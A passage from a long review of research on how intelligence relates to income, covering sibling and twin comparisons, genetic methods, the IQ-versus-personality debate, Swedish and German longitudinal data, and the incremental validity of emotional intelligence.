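| Below 80 | 128 | −21.1 | −1.6 | −$9,750 | −$9,462 |

The median gaps are roughly $340 to $530 per IQ point. In the top row the mean is far above the median, which suggests that a few very high earners pull it up. Murray measured everyone's earnings in the same calendar year, when the participants were 28 to 36, so older siblings had more time to build their careers. If first-borns score higher, this slightly inflates the apparent effect of intelligence on earnings.

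Murray (2002), in *IQ and Income Inequality in a Sample of Sibling Pairs from Advantaged Family Backgrounds*, used a narrower sample to find out how much inequality would remain if every child had a stable and fairly comfortable home. According to *The IQ Obstacle*, a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, the 733 pairs had parents who stayed married for at least the first seven years of the children's lives and whose median income was $64,586 in 2000 dollars. By their thirties, siblings with IQs below 80 had a median family income of $23,600. The median was $39,400 for IQs of 80 to 89, $52,700 for 90 to 109, $60,500 for 110 to 119 and $70,700 for 120 or above.

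The top group's median was therefore 34% above that of their siblings with middling IQs, and the bottom group's was 55% below. These figures are for household income, so they also depend on whether a person marries and what the spouse earns. The Wilson Quarterly's claim that "only one significant difference divided them" is too strong, because siblings with different IQs can also differ in health and character.

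Murray and his critics also disagreed about how much a child's family matters. After their sibling analysis, Korenman and Winship added many more measures of family background to the ordinary regressions and concluded that it mattered much more than *The Bell Curve* had estimated. Murray replied that such measures partly reflect the parents' own intelligence, which children inherit, so adding more of them makes the environment look too important. The sibling comparison can't settle this, because it removes the family's influence without measuring it. Murray accepts that growing up in a rich or stable family might have large effects on earnings. The dispute matters less for the return to intelligence, because both sides got nearly the same figure from siblings.

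Edwards and DeYoung used the same survey with a fuller set of tests. They split each person's score into the average for the siblings in the family and the person's distance from that average, and related both parts to later success. A weighted total of the tests, close to general intelligence, predicted occupational status with a coefficient of 0.53 between families and 0.40 within them. Education showed a similar gap, which they judged too large for measurement error to explain. They did not say this of income. The American data therefore agree fairly well that shared background accounts for part of the link between intelligence and schooling or occupation, but for little of the link with earnings once parental SES is controlled for.

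### Danish brothers

Danish records allow the same comparison on a much larger scale. In *The influence of familial factors on the association between IQ and educational and occupational achievement*, Hegelund, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues (2019) studied 364,193 men who had at least one full brother and had taken the draft board's intelligence test at about 18. They related the scores to marks in lower secondary school, the time until a man first received social benefits, and gross income at 30. They first analysed the men as unrelated individuals and then compared brothers.

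An appreciable part of each association came from things that brothers share. But after the researchers adjusted the ordinary analysis for background covariates, only the result for school marks still clearly differed from the comparison between brothers. For income, the ordinary adjustments did about as well as comparing brothers, which is also what Murray found with 3,802 Americans. In a sample of this size, the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

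The Danish result probably understates the return over a whole career, because the link between intelligence and income was still strengthening at age 30 in Strenze's pooled data.

### Test errors and identical twins

Measurement error in test scores also makes sibling estimates too low. Subtracting one sibling's score from another's removes much of the real variation in ability but none of the error.

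To see how much, let the scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of R. Then R is the variance of true ability and 1 − R is the variance of the error. If siblings' scores correlate at s, the difference between two siblings has a variance of 2(1 − s). Their errors are independent, so the error in the difference has a variance of 2(1 − R). Subtracting this leaves 2(R − s) for the true difference, so the reliability of the difference is

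(R − s) / (1 − s).

A good test might have a reliability (R) of 0.9. Siblings' scores correlate at about 0.5 (0.47 for Swedish brothers born between 1951 and 1968), so the difference between two siblings' scores would have a reliability of 0.8. Identical twins' scores might correlate at 0.85. The reliability of their difference would then be only 0.33, which means two thirds of the variance in the twins' IQ gaps would be error.

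The estimated return shrinks in the same proportion. If a true IQ point were worth $600 a year, a study of unrelated people would find $540, a study of siblings $480 and a study of identical twins $200. Someone who compared the three results might conclude that genes and upbringing explain most of the return, although in this example they explain none of it. (Errors in reported income are less harmful. They make the estimate less precise but don't pull it towards zero unless they are related to IQ.)

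Dividing by the reliability corrects the bias. For Murray's siblings, a reliability of 0.8 would raise the estimate from $453 to about $570 per point. For identical twins the correction is risky, because it depends heavily on R, the reliability of the test, which few people know precisely enough. With s at 0.85, the reliability of the difference is 0.67 if R is 0.95 but only 0.13 if R is 0.87, so the correction would multiply the estimate by 1.5 in the first case and by 7.5 in the second.

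Identical twins are still useful to study because they share practically all their genes as well as their parents. Comparisons of ordinary siblings can't rule out that the genes behind high scores also make people healthier or more persistent. Data on Swedish twins, matched to their conscription tests and official income records, show that the higher-scoring twin tends to earn more even when both have had the same amount of schooling. Error in twin comparisons makes any such link harder to find. However, it is often unclear why identical twins' scores differ, and the cause might be an early illness or a difficult birth that also affects earnings directly.

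### Schooling as part of the effect

Comparing twins with equal schooling is also a strict test, because schooling is one of the main ways intelligence could raise income. If a woman's reasoning ability gets her into medical school and she then earns a doctor's salary, comparing her only with other doctors leaves out most of what her ability has added to her income. Statisticians call schooling a mediator in this case, because it lies on the path from intelligence to income.

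The pooled correlations show how much can vanish. Intelligence correlates at 0.56 with education and, in the best samples, at 0.23 with income, while education correlates at 0.29 with salary. Holding education constant, the standardised coefficient for intelligence is

(0.23 − 0.56 × 0.29) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.10.

This calculation is rough because the correlations come from different collections of studies. The apparent effect falls by more than half, but that doesn't prove that education was the real cause.

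Murray's sibling data show how strongly ability affects schooling within a family. In 88% of the 228 pairs in which only one sibling had a bachelor's degree, the graduate had the higher IQ. The data also show a second problem with controlling for education. On a scale of occupational prestige, siblings with IQs of 120 or more scored 10.9 points above their siblings of average IQ. The gap was 7.6 points when both had degrees and 3.4 when neither did. Among pairs without degrees, siblings with IQs of 110 to 119 scored 1.7 points below their less intelligent siblings.

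Part of this shrinkage is the mediation just described. But Murray points out that people with the same schooling and different IQs are likely to differ in other ways. Only about one in five of the siblings he studied with middling IQs finished college, so those who did probably had unusual determination or some other advantage. About three quarters of those with IQs of 120 or above finished, and something may have held back the rest. Matching people on education therefore pairs high scorers with lower scorers who have more of these unmeasured advantages.

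Restricting a study to people in steady work creates the same problem. Siblings with IQs below 80 worked nearly ten weeks less in 1993 than their siblings with middling IQs, mostly because they were out of the labour force for part of the year. Korenman and Winship's earnings figure covers only year-round workers, so it leaves out whatever intelligence adds to income by keeping people in work.

Leaving education out of the equation can also mislead, because schooling raises test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. They included only designs that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of clever children to stay at school longer. Studies that tested the same people before and after they received different amounts of education found a gain of about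 1.2 IQ points per extra year. Studies of reforms that forced pupils to stay longer found a gain of about 2.1 points per year. Comparisons of children born just before and just after the school-entry cutoff date found about 5.2, although those children were young and the gain may partly fade.

This matters for the American survey, whose participants took the test at ages from about 15 to 23. Some had already been to college, which may have raised their scores. At 1 to 5 points a year, the 1.9 extra years of education in the top row of the table could account for 2 to 10 of the 22 IQ points if all of it had come before the test. Much of it came later, so the real contribution must be smaller. The Nordic conscript tests largely avoid this problem. An estimate that doesn't adjust for education may therefore be somewhat too high, but one that holds education constant is likely to be much too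 low.

### What polygenic scores predict

Genetic data offer another way to compare siblings. A genome-wide association study examines a very large number of places where people's DNA commonly differs, and estimates how strongly each variant goes with some trait, such as income. A polygenic score then adds up a person's variants:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Here g is the number of copies a person carries of a variant (0, 1 or 2), and w is the variant's weight from the association study. Each weight is tiny, so only the sum is useful. A person's score is fixed at conception, so neither schooling nor income can change it.

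A genetic score can still reflect the family's circumstances. Parents pass on genes and also provide a home, which their own genes may affect. If a variant makes people stay longer at school, a child who carries it probably has a parent who carries it too, and that parent may have bought more books or found a better neighbourhood. The variant will then correlate with the child's success even if it does nothing in the child. Ancestry can also create a misleading correlation, when a variant happens to be common in a prosperous region. So can mating, because educated people tend to marry each other. Over generations this links variants that have similar effects, so the estimated effect of each one includes part of the effect of the others.

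Genetic differences between siblings are free of nearly all this, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of each gene at random. If a genetic score predicts well between strangers but poorly between siblings, much of its predictive power must come from families, ancestry or mating patterns. Researchers generally find this for education.

Kweon and colleagues (2024) applied the method to income in *Associations between Common Genetic Variants and Income Provide Insights about the Socioeconomic Health Gradient*. Using data on 668,288 people of European descent, they found 162 regions of the genome associated with income, all with very small effects. Their polygenic score explained 1 to 5% of the variance in income. Only about a quarter of that came from direct genetic effects, meaning the effects of a person's own variants rather than of the family around them. The variance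 explained is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so a quarter of the variance corresponds to a coefficient about half as large. If a score one SD higher goes with 0.2 SD more income among unrelated people, it goes with about 0.1 SD more among siblings.

This is a much bigger drop than Murray found for IQ itself. The two results are compatible, because an income score reflects whatever went with earning well in the association study, including the advantages of having well-off parents, whereas an intelligence test measures something about the person who takes it. Kweon and colleagues also found a genetic correlation of 0.92 between income and education, so nearly the same genetic variants go with both. These variants could act through intelligence, persistence or health, and it isn't possible to tell which from the income score.

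Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the contamination earlier, when estimating the weights. *Family-GWAS Reveals Effects of Environment and Mating on Genetic Associations* pools family-based studies of 34 traits from 17 groups of participants. Such studies compare the variants a child inherited with those it could have inherited from the same parents, so each variant's weight reflects only chance differences in inheritance. Tan and colleagues found that environment and mating patterns distort the ordinary estimates for some traits. They didn't measure the return to intelligence, but their findings are a reason to distrust any estimate of that return based on ordinary genetic associations.

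### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants to estimate the effect of intelligence on income. It treats the inheritance of a variant as a small natural experiment. In an invented example, a variant raises intelligence by 0.02 SD and income by 0.004 SD. If it affects income only through intelligence, one SD of intelligence raises income by 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2 SD. Researchers repeat this for many variants and average the results.

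The calculation requires three assumptions. The variants must be associated with intelligence, which large samples can establish. They must be unrelated to anything else that affects income, such as ancestry or the parents' circumstances. And they must affect income only through intelligence. A variant can affect income through schooling if higher intelligence led to the schooling, but a variant that also makes people more patient or healthier violates this assumption.

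Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Genome-wide analysis identifies molecular systems and 149 genetic loci associated with income*, applied the technique to data on 286,301 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They concluded that intelligence is probably one of the causes linking genetic differences to differences in income. The direction agrees with the sibling studies, but the size of any estimate from such data is less certain. UK Biobank asked for household income, so a variant could affect it through the choice of a spouse. The participants were volunteers, who are better educated than the British population. Most importantly, the study compared people from different families, and the results of Kweon and of Tan show that parents and mating patterns affect such comparisons.

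A Mendelian randomization that compares siblings would satisfy the second assumption but would not help with the third, because a variant that raises both intelligence and patience does so in siblings too. It would also need very large samples, since siblings differ at fewer variants than strangers do and each variant has little effect.

### The size of the effect

The sibling studies make a return of zero very unlikely. Korenman and Winship's estimate for earnings is about six times its standard error, Murray's is nearly the same with and without the family term, and the data on Danish brothers also show a positive return. The size of the return is less certain. Murray's $453 per IQ point comes to about $6,800 a year for one SD of IQ, in 1993 dollars, or roughly 0.3 SD of earnings. That is near the top of the plausible range for rich countries in general, since rewards for skill are unusually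 large in the United States.

For a more typical country, the pooled correlation of 0.23 is a better starting point. Removing the effect of shared background leaves about 0.17 if it accounts for a quarter of the correlation, as comparisons of American siblings suggest for schooling, or about 0.12 if it accounts for half, as with the genetic score for income. Genes that affect both intelligence and other useful traits could lower the figure a little, while correcting sibling comparisons for test error would raise it. The defensible estimates range from 0.1 to 0.3 SD of income for each SD of intelligence, and the lower half of that range is more likely outside the United States.

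All these designs estimate what one person gains from being more intelligent while everyone else stays the same. Some of that gain may come from taking a college place or a promotion that someone else would have had, so raising everyone's intelligence might affect pay quite differently. If one person of average income gained 30 IQ points, their expected position would be between about the 58th and the 73rd percentile of earners.

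## Intelligence compared with personality and family background

A return of 0.1 to 0.3 SD of income for each SD of intelligence is hard to judge without a comparison, usually with personality or family background. Since 2016, economists and psychologists have argued about whether personality predicts success in life better than intelligence does, and they have reached opposite conclusions from the same survey.

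Most of this research describes personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Psychologists derived these broad traits from the words people use to describe each other's characters. Researchers usually measure them by asking people to rate themselves.

### Opposite answers from similar data

The argument began with *What Grades and Achievement Tests Measure* (Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2016). Researchers often treat school grades and achievement tests, which cover knowledge picked up at school and in life, as if they measured intelligence. Borghans and his colleagues suspected that both also reflect personality. They used data on 347 Dutch secondary school pupils, a cohort of British children born in one week of 1970, the American youth survey that began in 1979, and an American survey of adults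 called MIDUS. In each dataset, they compared how much of the variance IQ explained alone, personality explained alone, and the two explained together.

In the American youth survey, IQ correlated at 0.70 with the achievement test and at 0.46 with grades. Two personality measures, self-esteem and the belief that one controls one's own life, had a joint correlation of 0.41 with the test and 0.31 with grades. Among the British children, IQ correlated slightly more strongly than personality with achievement tests (0.51 against 0.45) but less strongly with grades (0.34 against 0.43). Borghans and colleagues concluded that grades and achievement tests predict adult outcomes better than IQ does because they also reflect personality. They added that personality by itself generally predicts those outcomes better than IQ, which prompted the reply.

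*The claim that personality is more important than intelligence* (Zisman and Ganzach, 2022) compared intelligence with the Big Five personality traits in six surveys, two of which the earlier paper had also used. The table shows the percentage of variance that intelligence and the Big Five each explained.

| Survey | Intelligence test | Education: intelligence | Education: Big Five | Pay: intelligence | Pay: Big Five |
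|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American youth, 1979 | Military (AFQT) | 27.0 | 2.9 | 14.8 | 2.2 |
| American youth, 1997 | Military (AFQT) | 32.8 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| American adolescents (Add Health) | Picture vocabulary | 12.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| American adults (MIDUS) | Short telephone test | 30.5 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| Wisconsin school leavers, 1957 | Verbal, spatial and numerical | 19.9 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
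| German adults (PIAAC) | Literacy and numeracy | 16.8 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Average | | 23.2 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Intelligence predicts education much better than the Big Five personality traits do in every survey, and it also predicts school grades much better (22.9% against 2.4% in the three surveys that recorded them). For pay, intelligence is on average only twice as predictive, and in Wisconsin the Big Five predicted pay better.

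### What counts as an intelligence test

Both American youth surveys used the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which combines arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary and reading. Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries (2022) objected in a reply, *Comment on "The claim that personality is more important than intelligence"*, that the AFQT is an achievement test. If personality raises AFQT scores, then some of what the table lists under intelligence is due to personality. They also said that the comparison between personality and IQ was a side result of their earlier paper, and that its point was that nobody should use achievement tests to measure intelligence.

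The objection matters for pay, because intelligence's lead over the Big Five personality traits nearly disappears without the AFQT surveys and the German literacy and numeracy tests. In the remaining three surveys, intelligence explains an average of 6.0% of the variance in pay and the Big Five explain 5.1%. The lead remains large for education, where intelligence explains 21% of the variance and the Big Five explain 7%.

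But the 1979 survey also includes conventional IQ scores from the school records of about 12% of its participants. Zisman and Ganzach found that these scores explained 7.5% of the variance in pay, half as much as the AFQT but over three times as much as the Big Five. Borghans and colleagues also found that IQ predicted wages better than personality in this survey. Their evidence that personality predicted wages better came from the British cohort and MIDUS.

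Personality may not be the reason the AFQT predicts pay better than the school IQ tests do. Participants took the AFQT at about 20, after different amounts of schooling, and schooling raises both test scores and pay. They took the IQ tests at various ages, some in early childhood, when scores predict less, although restricting the analysis to the more recent IQ tests did not change Borghans and colleagues' results much. Motivation is a problem for every test. Borghans and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Segal (2012) in which less conscientious men did better on IQ tests when offered a reward. The correlation between self-esteem and test scores could arise because doing well at school gives children confidence. The 2016 paper made no causal claims, so the later statement by Golsteyn and colleagues that achievement scores are partly a consequence of personality goes beyond that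 paper's evidence.

The British cohort's test was narrow. The children solved pattern puzzles at the age of 10, and their scores explained only about 1% of the variance in wages at 38. Golsteyn and colleagues regard such puzzles as close to a pure measure of intelligence. The psychologist Stankov disagrees in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* (2023), a review of both sides' measures. Such puzzles test fluid intelligence, but psychologists also count crystallised intelligence, which people build up by learning, and standard IQ tests cover both. Stankov considers the 1979 survey's measure, which was based on school IQ tests, the only proper measure of intelligence on either side.

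Salkever (2015) had already made a similar complaint about an earlier version of the economists' argument, *Identification Problems in Personality Psychology* (Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2011), replying that even its "IQ" scores did not come from true intelligence tests by the economists' own standard. The AFQT is a reasonable choice for finding out what an ordinary intelligence test predicts. Pattern puzzles may come closer to measuring reasoning without schooling, but a single set taken at age 10 is a poor guide to a person's general mental ability at 38.

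The two teams got different results from MIDUS even though both used the same telephone test and the same Big Five questionnaire to predict income. Both found that personality explained about 5% of the variance, but intelligence explained 1.8% in the first analysis and 9.1% in the second, by Zisman and Ganzach. Zisman and Ganzach had included 41 people with very high incomes whom the first team left out, but excluding them made little difference. They wrote twice to the other team's first author and received no answer, and the published reply does not mention the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, MIDUS is weak evidence for either side.

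### Short questionnaires and self-rated health

Intelligence tests also have an advantage over most personality questionnaires because they are longer. In both American youth surveys, the personality questionnaire had ten items, two for each of the Big Five traits, and answers to so few questions contain a lot of random error. Zisman and Ganzach corrected for this error and concluded that it did not explain intelligence's lead over personality. That is true for education, but for pay their corrected figures average 8.7% for intelligence and 5.7% for personality, and personality matches or beats intelligence in three of the six surveys.

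Sex differences have the opposite effect. In the Wisconsin survey, openness correlated at 0.24 with pay, largely because men scored higher on openness and also earned much more. After Zisman and Ganzach controlled for sex and parental background, intelligence added 3.1 percentage points to the variance explained and the Big Five added 1.7. With such controls, intelligence added more than the Big Five in all six surveys, averaging nearly 5 points compared with less than 2.

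The questionnaires also cover different things. For the British children, Borghans and colleagues had teachers' ratings of disorganised and antisocial behaviour, which the Big Five don't include. A teacher who has watched a child all year may know things that the child would not report. The teacher also knows how clever the child is, and this may affect the rating. In that cohort IQ and the personality measures correlated at 0.45, so it is difficult to attribute the predictive power they share to either one.

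The best evidence that grades reflect personality more than tests do comes from schools. *Beyond Competencies*, a study of German pupils, reports that in earlier research the Big Five personality traits explained 5 to 18% of the variance in ninth-graders' grades, but only 3 to 6% in standardised achievement tests. The low figures for tests suggest that personality, at least as the Big Five describe it, explains little of the variation in achievement scores.

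The comparison between IQ and personality depends as much on the choice of outcomes as on the choice of predictors. Borghans and colleagues looked at depression, health, life satisfaction, voting and arrests as well as wages and education. In the 1979 survey, IQ better predicted wages, physical health and staying off welfare, while personality better predicted mental health and voting. Zisman and Ganzach left out health and satisfaction because people rate these themselves, on scales much like those of a personality questionnaire. Someone in low spirits may tick both "anxious" and "poor health", which creates a correlation between the two answers. Their objection is sound for depression and satisfaction, but it doesn't apply to arrests or body weight, which personality predicted at least as well as IQ in the British data.

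Stankov describes research on survival, an outcome that doesn't depend on people's opinions of themselves. It compared 523 Australian national servicemen who died within about 16 years of enlisting with 1,786 who lived. The survivors had scored higher on the army's intelligence test. Absence without leave and psychiatric problems also predicted death by suicide, so both intelligence and something like character seem to have mattered.

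### Conscientiousness and earnings

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, dependable, hard-working and persistent, is only weakly correlated with salary. In the meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues, the correlation was 0.07, compared with 0.27 for cognitive ability. Zisman and Ganzach's six surveys also average 0.07 for conscientiousness, with a range from 0.03 in Wisconsin to 0.13 in the 1979 survey.

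Conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.07 with income, so someone 2 SDs above the mean in conscientiousness has an expected income near the 56th percentile. If the correlation for intelligence is 0.23, someone equally far above the mean in intelligence has an expected income near the 68th percentile. The simple correlation slightly understates what conscientiousness is worth, because women rate themselves as more conscientious than men do and earn less. In regressions that hold constant sex, parental background, intelligence and the other four Big Five traits, one SD of conscientiousness goes with an average of 0.08 SD more log pay. One SD of intelligence goes with 0.23 SD more. The two traits are almost uncorrelated, so someone above average in both can expect to gain from each.

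The figure may be low partly because people compare themselves with those around them. A surgeon who works sixty hours a week may give herself a middling score if her colleagues do the same. Zisman and Ganzach accept that their results don't prove that intelligence matters more than personality, since people may be poor judges of their own characters. They point out that interviews and colleagues' ratings predict success at work better than trait questionnaires do.

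### Swedish conscripts rated by a psychologist

In the Swedish enlistment interview, a trained psychologist assesses young men, so researchers don't have to rely on self-ratings. Lindqvist and Vestman used the psychologist's general rating of how well each man would cope with military service. Unlike the leadership score, this rating covers men at every level of the cognitive test. They linked this rating and the cognitive test score to wages, earnings and unemployment in 2006 for men born between 1965 and 1974.

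Both scores predicted wages. The cognitive score was the stronger predictor for men in skilled jobs and for differences in earnings above the median. Near the tenth percentile of earnings, the interview score's effect was two and a half to four times as large as the cognitive score's, depending on the method. Men with low interview scores were also much more likely to be unemployed than men with low cognitive scores, and they stayed unemployed for longer. The cognitive score had no clear effect on how long unemployment lasted.

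Lindqvist and Vestman attribute the difference to the kinds of work people do. Reliability and getting on with others help in nearly any job, especially management, while reasoning ability adds most to output in skilled work. A warehouse worker who is slow at logic puzzles can still do the job well, but can lose it by quarrelling with the foreman or failing to turn up.

This is a much better result for personality than the questionnaires gave, but the interview score does not measure character alone. The psychologist knew each man's cognitive score and had read about his schooling and home life, so a high rating may partly reflect ability or a good home. Controlling for the cognitive score removes some of this overlap. The ratings are also less reliable than the test because they come from one conversation with a stranger. Their effects would probably be larger if the army had measured character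 as precisely as reasoning.

### The rising value of working with others

The Swedish figures for 2006 come from a period when the wage gain associated with a higher interview score was rising. Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2022), in *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill*, followed the wages of Swedish men from 1992 to 2013 and found that this gain rose steadily, most of all in the private sector and among the best paid. Men with high interview scores increasingly moved into jobs that involved abstract, varied and social tasks, and many of those jobs also demanded high cognitive ability. The return to the interview score also rose most in these jobs, compared with the return to the cognitive score.

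Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found a similar shift in the United States. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of workers in jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points, while the share in jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little interaction fell by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew particularly strongly in jobs that require both mathematical and social skills.

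In Deming's explanation, teamwork is a form of trade. Suppose Ann and Ben each have to write one report and check one set of accounts. Ann needs two hours for a report and six for a set of accounts, while Ben needs six for a report and two for a set of accounts. If they work alone, each needs eight hours. If Ann writes both reports and Ben checks both sets of accounts, each needs four, plus the time they spend explaining the work to each other. If that takes three hours, each saves only one hour. If they are good at explaining and listening and need only half an hour, each saves three and a half.

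In this model, social skill makes it easier for workers to trade tasks, and intelligence raises how much they produce per hour. The two effects multiply, so more intelligent workers gain more from social skill. The model therefore predicts that rising demand for social skill need not reduce the return to intelligence, and may raise it for people who have both.

Deming tested this with the American youth surveys of 1979 and 1997, and found that social skills were associated with a much larger gain in pay and employment in the later survey. The measures are rough. For the 1979 group he used how sociable people said they were and whether they had joined clubs and sports teams at school, and for the 1997 group he used questions about extraversion. This difference could account for some of the apparent increase. The Swedish evidence shows the same trend and is stronger on this point because the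 army rated the men in much the same way throughout.

### Family background over a career

Parental SES correlates with income about as strongly as intelligence does in Strenze's pooled data, but the two overlap. In Zisman and Ganzach's regressions on six surveys, which hold intelligence, sex and personality constant, one SD of parental SES predicts an average of 0.09 SD more pay, well under half the figure for intelligence. This comparison somewhat understates the influence of parents, because any advantage that a good home brings by raising a child's test score is counted under intelligence.

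*Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025) compares how strongly intelligence and parental SES predict success over people's careers. It uses data on 4,374 people in four German states whom researchers followed from about age 12, in 1991, until they were nearly 40. They took verbal, numerical, spatial and pattern tests at school. Parental SES combined the parents' education and job status, but not their income. The table shows the difference in income or occupational status, in SDs, associated with a one-SD difference in each predictor when the other is held constant.

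| Career stage | Income: intelligence | Income: parental SES | Status: intelligence | Status: parental SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Age 30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Nearly 40 | not significant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

One standard deviation of childhood intelligence was associated with 13% more income in a first job, or about €200 a month on an average of €1,540. Intelligence was the stronger predictor of status at every stage. It was also the stronger predictor of income at first, but had become the weaker one by age 40.

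Further regressions show when the change happened. Among people with the same starting income, those with higher childhood intelligence earned more at 30 (0.12 SD for each SD of intelligence), while parental SES made no clear difference. Among people with the same income at 30, those with higher parental SES earned more at 40 (0.11 SD), while intelligence didn't predict income at 40. Taken at face value, these results mean that intelligence helps incomes grow during people's twenties and family background helps during their thirties.

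There are several reasons to doubt that pattern. In Strenze's data the correlation between intelligence and income is highest in the late thirties, and an American study by Ganzach (2011) found that intelligence gains importance over a career while parental background loses it. In the German study's own tests, which also took education into account, neither predictor's weight changed by a statistically significant amount. Fewer people took part in the last survey than at 30, and 63% of the sample were women, many of them presumably with young children at that age. The study used monthly income instead of hourly pay, so a doctor who works half-time because she has children may appear to earn less than a full-time clerk.

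Education had a much larger and steadier role. When the analysis included years of schooling and training, neither intelligence nor parental SES had any remaining effect on income. One SD of education went with 0.24 SD more income in the first job, 0.28 SD at 30 and 0.32 SD at 40. Childhood intelligence strongly predicted education, with a coefficient of 0.54, compared with 0.24 for parental SES. Multiplying each of these coefficients by the one linking education to income gives the part of the effect that runs through schooling. At 30 it is 0.54 × 0.28 = 0.15 SD for intelligence, out of a total of 0.21, and 0.24 × 0.28 = 0.07 SD for parental SES, out of 0.09.

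Intelligence therefore still pays in Germany, but mostly through qualifications. *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* attributes this to a school system that sorts pupils into tracks and to vocational certificates that show employers precisely what an applicant can do. The certificates continued to matter even among people who had earned the same at 30. In such a system, bright people who leave school without them have few later chances to turn ability into income, however well they perform at work.

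## Emotional intelligence and political skill beyond general ability

Qualifications, personality and family background leave most of the differences in people's success unexplained, and popular books often attribute the rest to skill with people. Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller on emotional intelligence spread the idea that it predicts job performance better than general intelligence does. A 1999 magazine article claimed that emotional skills account for "close to 90 percent" of what separates outstanding leaders from average ones (quoted in Harms and Credé, 2010, *Emotional Intelligence and Transformational and Transactional Leadership*).

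If emotional skill explains success that intelligence doesn't, it should predict success among equally intelligent people. Psychologists call this incremental validity, meaning how much a new measure improves a prediction that already uses the older measures.

### Scored tests and self-descriptions

Emotional intelligence is skill in perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Ability tests measure it with scored questions. In the best known, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, people name the emotion that a picture conveys, match emotions to sensations such as colours and tastes, and say how they would manage feelings in an imagined situation. For example, a question about managing feelings might describe a colleague in tears after losing a client and ask how well each of four responses would calm her. Nobody can prove which response is best, so the highest marks go to the answers that experts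 or most other test-takers choose, and someone who understood emotions better than the experts could lose marks.

Mixed measures of emotional intelligence are questionnaires in which people describe their personality and self-confidence as well as their emotional skill. *Does leadership still not need emotional intelligence?* (Dasborough, Ashkanasy and colleagues, 2022) is an exchange of letters about such questionnaires, in which Dasborough, Ashkanasy and Humphrey defend research on emotional intelligence and Harms, Credé and Wood criticise it. The critics pick out two items from a popular mixed measure, "I like my friends" and "I fight with people". People with emotional skill probably do fight less, but fighting is a result of lacking the skill, not a measure of it. A researcher who uses the questionnaire to predict conflict at work is therefore partly predicting conflict from people's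 own reports of how much they fight.

Other questionnaires focus more closely on emotions but still ask people to rate themselves. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* gives the example "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others," and people can easily tell which answer makes them look better.

Self-rating questionnaires and ability tests also give different results. *Emotional Intelligence*, a research summary by Joseph and Newman (2015), reports that women score about half a standard deviation higher than men on ability tests but no higher on questionnaires. Either women underrate themselves, men overrate themselves, or the two measures capture different things.

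The word "intelligence" suits ability tests better. Joseph and Newman cite a 2014 study in which the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test fitted into a standard model of intelligence as a measure of another specific ability, alongside verbal and quantitative skills. But if emotional intelligence is part of intelligence, it will overlap with general mental ability (GMA). Schulte, Ree and Carretta (2004) found a correlation of 0.45 between the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test and a short conventional intelligence test. GMA, agreeableness and sex together had a multiple correlation of 0.62 with the emotional intelligence scores, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error.

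### How much a second test adds

Let r₁ be the correlation of GMA with job performance, r₂ the correlation of emotional intelligence with job performance, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two predictors. Together they explain this share of the variance in performance:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

GMA alone explains r₁². Subtracting that leaves the part that emotional intelligence adds:

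gain = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²).

If emotional intelligence predicted performance only because it overlaps with GMA, its correlation with performance would be r₁r₁₂. The gain from adding it to GMA depends on how much the actual correlation differs from that product.

*The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (O'Boyle, Humphrey and colleagues, 2011) gives a reasonable figure for r₂. It pooled studies of three types of measure and found corrected correlations with job performance from 0.24 to 0.30, with ability tests the lowest. If r₂ is 0.24, r₁₂ is 0.45 and r₁ is the classic figure of 0.51 for GMA, then r₁r₁₂ is 0.23, almost equal to r₂. The gain is (0.24 − 0.23)² / 0.80, or about a hundredth of one percent.

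That result depends heavily on the disputed figure for GMA. The table repeats the calculation with the newer estimates of 0.31 and 0.22. Its last column uses a smaller overlap of 0.25, because the 0.45 figure comes from a single study.

| Correlation of GMA with performance | Variance explained by GMA alone | Added by emotional test (overlap 0.45) | Added by emotional test (overlap 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
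| 0.51 | 26.0% | 0.01% | 1.4% |
| 0.31 | 9.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.22 | 4.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

A test of emotional intelligence that looks worthless under the old estimate of how well GMA predicts performance could add half as much as GMA itself under the newest, lower estimate. Even then, the two tests together would leave more than 90% of the variance unexplained, so emotional intelligence would still not be a good predictor.

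The published gains for ability tests are close to the top row of the table. Joseph and Newman say their 2010 meta-analysis found a gain of 0.2% of the variance, and O'Boyle and colleagues found 0.4%. Both controlled for the Big Five personality traits as well as GMA. O'Boyle and colleagues used a correlation of 0.56 for GMA, which is higher than any in the table, so their 0.4% is probably too low if the recent estimates for GMA are right.

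The supporters in the 2022 letters make a related point using uncorrected correlations with job performance: 0.21 for ability tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 0.23 for crystallised intelligence and 0.14 for fluid intelligence in a dissertation they cite. The critics answer that employers had probably hired many of those workers on their intelligence scores, which would restrict the range of scores and weaken the correlation for intelligence. The objection is reasonable, but researchers have not settled this step in the argument about GMA.

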